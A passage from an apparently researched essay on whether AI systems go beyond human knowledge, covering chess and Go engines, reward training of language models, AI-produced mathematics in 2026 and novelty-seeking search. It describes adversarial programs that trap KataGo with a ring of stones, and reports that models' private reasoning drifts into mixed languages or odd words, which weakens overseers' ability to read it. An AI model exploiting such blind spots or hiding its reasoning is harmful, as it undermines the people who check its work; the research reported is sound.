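Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages fit tests of 12 or 16 puzzles, which would mean the players gained five, three, two and one correct answers. Since all four received the teaching, nobody knows how much they would have improved through practice alone.

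The study suggests that some of what AlphaZero discovered is within human reach, as Deutsch would expect. But the study could hardly have found a concept beyond human reach, because the researchers had discarded any concept that another network failed to learn from examples. The grandmasters' comments also suggest that the concepts often combined familiar principles in ways that went against traditional advice, rather than introducing a new kind of idea. Schut and colleagues suspect that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't share them.

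### Human Go after 2016

Go players had to learn from machines without an organised course, and they left a much larger record. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the superhuman program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. Each grade compared the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after KataGo's best move. The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2017.

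Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of move quality. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

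Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement in human play. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves after that point also got better. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

A natural experiment supports the claim that AI caused the improvement, which the dates alone don't prove. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to AI programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Younger players gained the most.

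The burst of novelty may not have lasted. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a study of four centuries of recorded Go, describes the disruption to openings as modest and short-lived. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. This is compatible with the results of Shin and colleagues, whose data end only five years after AlphaGo's victory.

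Evidence suggests that studying with the same programs makes people play more alike. On an online chess platform, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.59 between players' past exposure to AI feedback and the variety of their openings as a group. In Go, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how much the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained positions with more of this interdependence, which brings their play closer to that of the engines.

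*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an experiment in which researchers replayed 300 years of human Go matches with an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero. The more recent the match, the more often the algorithm chose the same moves as the players. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such an algorithm became public, and copying may explain that part of the rise. Copying can't explain the earlier rise, which is therefore better evidence that very different players converge on the same moves when they play well.

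### Weak opponents that win

The best Go programs are far stronger than any person by the usual measure. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero has an Elo rating of 5,185 and that no human has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, that gap means a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Programs that play Go badly by ordinary standards can beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that researchers trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. In the most effective attack, the attacking program induces KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds it. KataGo does not respond to the threat in time and loses the whole ring. The attack worked even when KataGo's search visited positions ten million times per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry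 out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo probably has this weakness because a program playing itself has the same blind spot as its opponent. Neither side sets the trap, so the program never loses a game by making the mistake. The rules of Go cover every possible ring of stones, but self-play scores the program only in the positions it reaches. The results also form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs can beat the attackers, and the attackers beat KataGo.

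KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 the main developer added positions from that attacker too, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching far more deeply. Both win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the added training had some effect. But the new attacks used different shapes inside the ring, a change that made little difference to the best play and that people could handle easily. KataGo seems to have learned to resist particular versions of the trap more readily than the trap in general.

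Unlike move 37, this difference from human thought is a weakness. A person as strong as KataGo in ordinary games would almost certainly notice that a large group was about to die. Training on wins produced a form of competence that differs from people's in both its strengths and its weaknesses.

### Learning rules found by machine

All these programs discovered how to play, but people had written their learning rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether machines could find alternatives to basic ideas such as the value function, a forecast of future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presented a machine-discovered learning rule that outperformed hand-designed ones.

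The agents choose actions and also make predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. The learning rule is itself a neural network, which receives an agent's recent outputs and rewards and sets targets for the agent's next update. The researchers trained this network on the experience of many agents in many environments, adjusting it so that agents who followed the rule later earned more reward.

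*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a 2026 blog summary of the study, reports that a learning rule discovered on 57 Atari video games averaged 13.86, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On this scale, random play normally scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked in games that were not used to discover it, and a version discovered on a wider range of environments performed even better.

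Oh and colleagues found that the predictions carried information that standard methods don't single out, about upcoming large rewards and upcoming changes in how undecided the agent would be about its next actions. The rule is a new way to learn, within a framework of agents, predictions and updates that people designed. The researchers could explain part of what the predictions meant, so the rule isn't completely opaque.

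### Rules, trials and scores

Chess, Go and Atari games all have exact rules, an unambiguous score and trials that are easy to repeat. AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules to compute where a move leads without playing it. The Atari agents learned from experience rather than from a description of the game, but they still needed a simulator that applied the rules correctly every time. A simulator of a hospital or an economy is only an approximation, and a learner that tries millions of strategies may find one that works only because of an error in the simulator.

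Quick, safe trials probably matter more. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on about 4.1 billion positions, taking no more than 30 from each game on average, so it must have played at least 136 million games. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need more than 15,000 years to match that. Where each trial takes a month or can injure someone, a system can't start from random behaviour and has to get its initial behaviour from another source, most obviously people. Even 136 million games don't guarantee sound play in every position, as attacks on the similarly trained KataGo showed.

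The clear score is the hardest of the three to replace. People accepted move 37 as brilliant partly because AlphaGo won. If a machine proposed an equally surprising policy for a central bank, nobody could replay the economy to see whether it was right, and people would disagree about which outcome was best. The system could learn from people's scores of its proposals, but it would then be learning what people approve of, and people might well have rejected move 37.

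## How far language models go beyond the human record

Language models get their initial behaviour from people, because they first learn to predict what people have written. Suppose that 60% of writers who compare time to something choose a river and 40% choose a thief. As with AlphaZero's move probabilities, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. Giving any probability to a comparison that nobody has used raises the loss, however good the comparison is, because it leaves less probability for the words people did use.

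Predicting a text well can still require more ability than writing it did. A writer can produce the sentence "8,633 is the product of 89 and 97" by multiplying, but a model that predicts the end of the sentence from its beginning has to factor 8,633, which is harder. A model can also combine facts from writers who never read one another. But real training falls far short of perfect prediction. Karpathy treats imitation of human text as the original behaviour, to which everything else is added.

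Training on rewards can make a model less tied to human behaviour, because a reward specifies only a result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use heavily for mathematics and programming, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

However, the model learns only from its own attempts. If it makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one earns a reward is about 8%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to 0.0008%, so training will almost never have a success to reinforce. Some developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. So the model moves away from human text mostly by doing more often what it already does occasionally.

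### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reward training may therefore give a model new abilities, or it may only make the model use more reliably the abilities it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

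$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Averaged over a set of problems, this gives the share that a model can be expected to solve within $k$ attempts.

In a hypothetical comparison, a base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 70 times as many problems on average. More attempts don't raise its score, but the base model also reaches 70% after about 120 attempts per problem, and about 92% after 256.

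Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in this way. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reward training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

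With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved in one problem set. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

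"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning was already within the range of their base models, and that the training had narrowed this range. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did introduce new patterns of reasoning.

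Whether this shows that reward training creates no abilities depends on what counts as an ability. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues accept this, but argue from the fact that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice. But one correct answer in 256 is useful only if it can be identified. A program can check the answer to a sum, but someone with 256 different answers to a medical question wouldn't know which to trust.

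Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is $10^{-20}$, too low for it to succeed in any practical number of attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the chance is about 35%. Yue and colleagues could hardly have seen this effect, because they mostly used problems that the base models could solve within a few hundred attempts.

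Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. In 2025 a team at Nvidia used a method they called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model was small and had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the result doesn't directly test what a large base model contains.

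*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also supports the view that reinforcement learning can give language models new abilities. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could help because practice on simpler problems might raise the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred, often enough for the model to start receiving rewards for it. AlphaZero instead used search, which could find good moves to which its network gave a low probability.

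The evidence supports a limited version of the claim by Yue and colleagues. Short reward training on moderately hard problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and can make some rare successes rarer. The evidence doesn't show that longer training has the same limit. The strongest systems would be the best test, but companies rarely release their base models, so outsiders usually can't compare them with the trained versions.

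### Different models, similar answers

Repeated attempts help only if they differ, and language models often repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each. To compare the replies, they used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

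$$\frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the lists of numbers representing two replies point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, and models from two different companies used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

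These figures are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Replies to different requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains even with this stricter comparison.

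Counting the ideas avoids much of this difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. Many of the rarer comparisons came from replies that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, 85% compared time to a river, and the replies were as varied as an even choice among 1.9 comparisons. In the original study's data, the share for rivers was about 90%.

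That is very little variety, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Marcus Aurelius compared time to a river in the second century, and people asked today might often do the same. The fairest comparison would be with several hundred people who each answer once, because someone who answers 50 times remembers the earlier answers, whereas a model that starts afresh each time does not.

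Rewards can reduce variety even when people like several answers almost equally. If raters give the river metaphor 8.0 points and the thief metaphor 7.9, a model that uses the river 60% of the time and the thief the rest of the time scores 7.96 on average. It can score 8.0 by always using the river. Training can thus make a model less like the people it learned from by reducing its variety, without adding anything new.

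It isn't clear how much of the measured similarity comes from this. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share training data or learn from text that other models wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so at least some alternatives were still available.

### The same mistakes

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this in 349 models on one leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 that assessed CVs. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially, and more accurate models agreed more. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The paper identified no public link between them, but a hidden link seems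 more likely than separate convergence to explain such close agreement.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit the value of majority voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 99.6% of the time. A majority vote of 15 real models was right 84.3% of the time, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

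Mistakes that models share may show how closely they follow the human record. Examiners choose wrong options that tempt people, and the texts that models learn from may contain the same confusions. Similar internal representations could also lead to similar mistakes. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether models choose the wrong answers that people choose most often. If they do, the errors are probably inherited. If models agree with one another but not with people, their shared errors would not be simply human.

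### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot copy the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. But it could still solve the problem with an old method, and even a new method might not involve thinking that people would find strange.

It can even be hard to tell whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had marked these ten as open because he didn't know of the papers that solved them.

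A year later, a model produced new results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, open as of August 2026, that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

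With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five conjectures in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture and all four at another, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. If its chance of success in those attempts had averaged even 2%, 172 failures in a row would have been unlikely. This pattern looks more like the trained model in the pass@k example than the base model, although a few attempts at each conjecture can't show that any of them is beyond Astra's reach.

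One of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest member of a set of $n$ numbers can be. Doubling each time gives $2^{n-1}$, half of $2^n$, and people had brought this down to about 0.22 of $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large enough set has a largest member below that fraction of $2^n$.

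OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, which produced 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. So a large system of agents working for weeks doesn't explain the typical result.

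Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI had not endorsed the findings.

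A computer can confirm that a Lean proof proves the theorem it states, but not that the accompanying paper contains the same argument. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a well-known question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the paper didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

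These problems cast doubt on the count of 372, but not on the whole release. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. Bloom roughly estimated that, as of August 2026, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. By any ordinary standard, language models now produce mathematical results that were not in the human record.

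### Where the methods come from

Many of these results combine or extend existing human methods. The most striking one in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter here lie between 0 and 1 on one axis, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie at exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in thin, narrowing strips at the edges of this range. The model's paper rules out any above 7/8 and, by symmetry, any below 1/8.

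Leech and colleagues consider the result unprecedented if true. Someone outside OpenAI has checked its Lean proof, and the formal statement is only nine lines long, so there is little room for it to differ from the claimed result. Leech and colleagues rate the originality of the method much lower. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. So a result that experts had thought far out of reach may have needed only a modest new idea.

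The Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, is a similar case. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first of the problem's two parts, and a committee of five physicists accepted it in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. The model seems to have progressed by applying more sustained and skilled work to a known programme than human mathematicians had.

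Other solutions have relied on more surprising connections. Quanta Magazine describes one, from before August 2026, that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Humans had developed that branch, and the model's contribution was to apply it somewhere new. But human mathematicians make many of their best discoveries the same way, so it is fair to call such a method new.

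Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, because AI had often solved obscure ones with routine changes to known techniques. He expected that solutions to his 68 problems would very probably, though not certainly, contain important new ideas. Astra solved one of them with an elementary argument. Erdős and two colleagues had asked about infinite networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that after deleting a few links from any finite part, two colours are enough to give linked points in that part different colours. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part.

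The repeated solutions offer a rare chance to count directly how many ways one model finds to do the same thing. After a first, superficial look, Adamczewski and Bloom sorted the six solutions to the colouring problem into three distinct arguments, and four proofs of another conjecture also into three. They found the two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture essentially the same, and they stress that whether two proofs really differ is subjective. Still, a model that writes about a river almost every time can find three different arguments for solving a hard problem. One possible reason is that Lean accepts any valid proof, whereas a human rater prefers some metaphors to others.

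Different models also reach the same new results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the observation that two other models proved one of Astra's results when asked to. Knowing that the problem was worth attempting helped. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of the same conjecture about the difficulty of computation. If the two proofs use the same idea, it may be the natural one, or both models may have been extending the same human papers.

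Root.cz also reports that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers. It suggests that AI is beginning to build general tools. A shared framework would be stronger evidence of a new method than any single proof. But independent mathematicians hadn't yet published a full check of the proofs, and it takes time to find out how much of a framework already existed.

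### Whether the thinking is strange

A proof can be hard to read just because it is long, like the one about Pythagorean triples. The Yang–Mills proof has 1,147 pages and about a million lines of Lean, and Mint reports that the committee members don't claim to understand it fully. They checked instead that the Lean statement matched the problem. Much of that length may be routine detail. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

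People have already made sense of some of the new ideas. The disproof of the 1931 conjecture constructs a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers) with special properties. While trying to understand it, Bloom reinterpreted the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this more natural. The model's approach may have been less natural than a person's would be, but an expert understood the result within weeks.

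People may also find more in a model's proof than its task required. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist story from December 2026, describes an OpenAI proof about the limits of computation. After publication, outside researchers noticed that the proof also settled a harder problem, which was not the model's main task and which OpenAI had missed in its announcement.

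The reasoning that a model writes before its answer would be better evidence about its thinking than the finished proof, which it writes for people to read. Rewards for correct answers do not push this reasoning to stay in ordinary language, and researchers have seen it drift. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a base model it had trained directly with rewards, mixed languages in its reasoning. An extra reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. Later that year, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in non-standard ways in its reasoning.

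Odd wording in a model's reasoning doesn't prove that the model thinks in an unusual way. A bilingual person may switch languages in private notes, and a mathematician's shorthand can be unreadable to a colleague. The wording may also have changed for no reason if training didn't score it. Researchers could test whether the odd words matter by replacing them with ordinary ones partway through a problem and letting the model continue. If it then solved fewer problems, the odd words were probably helping, and if not, they were more likely incidental. Even readable reasoning may leave out much of the computation that produces the answer.

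Outsiders have little of this reasoning to study for the most impressive results. OpenAI released summaries for only ten of the October results, and Leech and colleagues object that the company calls these summaries "reasoning traces". Epoch AI has published full transcripts of some of Astra's attempts, including its reasoning and the code it ran. Mathematicians could compare these with how they would approach the same problems and look for steps that work but that no expert would have thought to try.

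## Searching for variety instead of one best solution

Game-playing programs and language models learn by improving a score, and many of them behave in less varied ways as they improve. Some researchers have instead built search programs that collect different behaviours. These programs test more directly how many forms of intelligent behaviour machine learning can reach, because they keep solutions that ordinary training would discard.

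### When a score points the wrong way

A finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when someone with a finger in each end tries to pull free. To escape, the person must first push both fingers further in. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use this toy to illustrate deception, which occurs when improving a score leads a search away from the solution. If the score is the distance between the fingers, the first step towards escape lowers it, so a program that keeps only improvements will never take that step.

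The idea was tested on simulated robots that had to get through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm improved the networks by copying successful ones with random changes. The ordinary version gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line, so a robot that finished in a dead end near the goal scored well. In the harder of two mazes, the search had to explore places with much lower scores before any robot could reach the goal.

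Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its mean distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours seen so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest behaviour among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were novel when they appeared. In the maze, a behaviour was the robot's final position, and the distances were squared. If $k$ is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 3. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away has a novelty of about 122, so the algorithm prefers it as a parent even if it is further from the goal.

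| Basis for choosing parents | Easier maze: runs solved | Harder maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, aiming for the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later repeated novelty search with the best settings found. Novelty search solved the two mazes in 49 and 48 of 50 runs, and two even harder mazes in 39 and 24.

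Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to be deceptive, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such problems are. A score based on distance along the corridors would have guided the robots well, but calculating that distance requires knowing the route. Novelty search is therefore most useful when the intermediate steps are unknown.

Although there are infinitely many possible networks, a search for novelty doesn't wander forever in the maze, because the walls limit where a robot can stop. Once robots have stopped in all the places that are easy to reach, only those that can steer round obstacles finish anywhere new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could count as novel just by driving into empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for a search using the ordinary score. The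 method helps with some problems and not others, as the No Free Lunch theorem would lead us to expect.

### Stepping stones in Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that turned the coordinates of each point into a colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site made a new set by randomly changing their networks. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from. Kumar, Clune and colleagues report in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that people discovered thousands of interesting pictures this way, although the vast majority of such networks draw meaningless blobs.

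The ancestors of a Picbreeder picture often looked nothing like it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Someone who wanted a car would have had no reason to start by breeding faces. Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, reports in workshop slides that an evolutionary program typically did terribly when its target was a finished Picbreeder image, even after 30,000 generations.

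That failure depends on the search method as well as the objective. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network to draw a skull, Picbreeder's best-known picture, and the copy was practically identical. But they trained the network on the finished picture, a target that the people who bred the original didn't have.

### The same picture from a tangled network

The copied skull is produced very differently from the original. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single parameter can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. The copy's network calculates the two sides largely separately, and changing any parameter distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

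Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal activity a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing in several separate places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They suggest that the order of discovery explains the difference. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found the skull, so the skull inherited it. Gradient descent trained the copy directly on the finished picture, without an earlier stage that established symmetry.

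They suspect that large models have the same defect and that it limits their ability to generalise, learn and create. There is little evidence for this. Their detailed comparisons cover three pictures, each drawn by one small network. The two methods also differ in ways other than whether they have a fixed goal. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and people chose which ones survived. Human taste may have favoured regular pictures, and therefore regular networks. An earlier study used the same growth method with a target picture and got needlessly large networks, which suggests that having a target does matter, though size is only an indirect sign of tangling.

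Kumar and colleagues' evidence on language models is mostly uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but it got the same sum wrong every time when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Its arithmetic may have become unified, or it may have learned enough separate rules to cover both cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

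A more recent experiment suggests that orderly representations don't require an open-ended search. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network alongside a second that learned to compress the first's internal activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. With this addition, gradient descent produced a butterfly from visibly more regular parts. The addition also helped a transformer learning division modulo 97 generalise to new problems in less than a tenth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone, a standard technique that keeps parameters small. Two of the authors also worked on the skull paper. The new result is evidence that ordinary training produces tangled networks because nothing in the objective discourages them.

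### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search gives no credit for quality. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, looks for good solutions of many different kinds:

1. Choose behaviour descriptors, the measured features by which solutions should differ. For a walking robot, these might be its speed and how high it lifts its feet.
2. Divide the range of each descriptor into bins. Each combination of bins is a cell.
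3. Test some random solutions and store each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
4. Pick a stored solution, change it slightly and test the result.
5. Store the new solution if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. Then return to step 4.

If robots are scored on how much energy they save, an inefficient robot that lifts its feet high keeps its place even when thousands of low-stepping robots are more efficient, because the low-steppers compete for other cells. Its descendants may eventually be excellent. The method can reach good solutions through poor ones, as long as the poor ones differ from the rest in a way the descriptors measure.

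With many descriptors, the map becomes too large to fill. Two descriptors with ten bins each give 100 cells, but ten such descriptors give 10 billion. A computer that tested a million solutions a day would need more than 27 years to fill them, even if every test filled a new cell. MAP-Elites can therefore explore only a few kinds of difference thoroughly.

In 2015 Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used the method to help a six-legged robot cope with injury. Their descriptors were the share of time each foot spent on the ground, divided into five levels, which gave $5^6$ = 15,625 cells. A simulation filled about 13,000 of these with the fastest gait found for each. Because the map held many gaits and not just the fastest one for a healthy robot, the real robot had alternatives to try when the researchers damaged it. It tried promising gaits from the map and used each result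 to revise its estimates of how well similar gaits would work. It usually found a working gait in less than two minutes.

The search also filled the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground, which the researchers had expected to stay empty. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Deliberate variety helps in chess too. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero players and rewarded them both for winning and for playing differently from one another. The team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as an ordinary AlphaZero, including positions inspired by the physicist Roger Penrose that mislead chess engines. The players also specialised in different openings, and choosing the best player for each opening added 50 Elo points, enough to score about 57% against an otherwise equal opponent. The team also solved more puzzles than a less varied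 team, so its advantage came not only from having more attempts at each puzzle. Since similar networks could find moves that AlphaZero missed, some of its blind spots were due to how it was trained.

A search may also be able to preserve useful variety without measuring novelty. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the score in a maze by region, so that a robot can survive selection by doing well in just one region. With 16 or 64 regions, this method outperformed MAP-Elites. The result weakens the case for rewarding difference directly, but splitting the score by location gives the search much the same information as using location as a descriptor.

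### Novel and learnable

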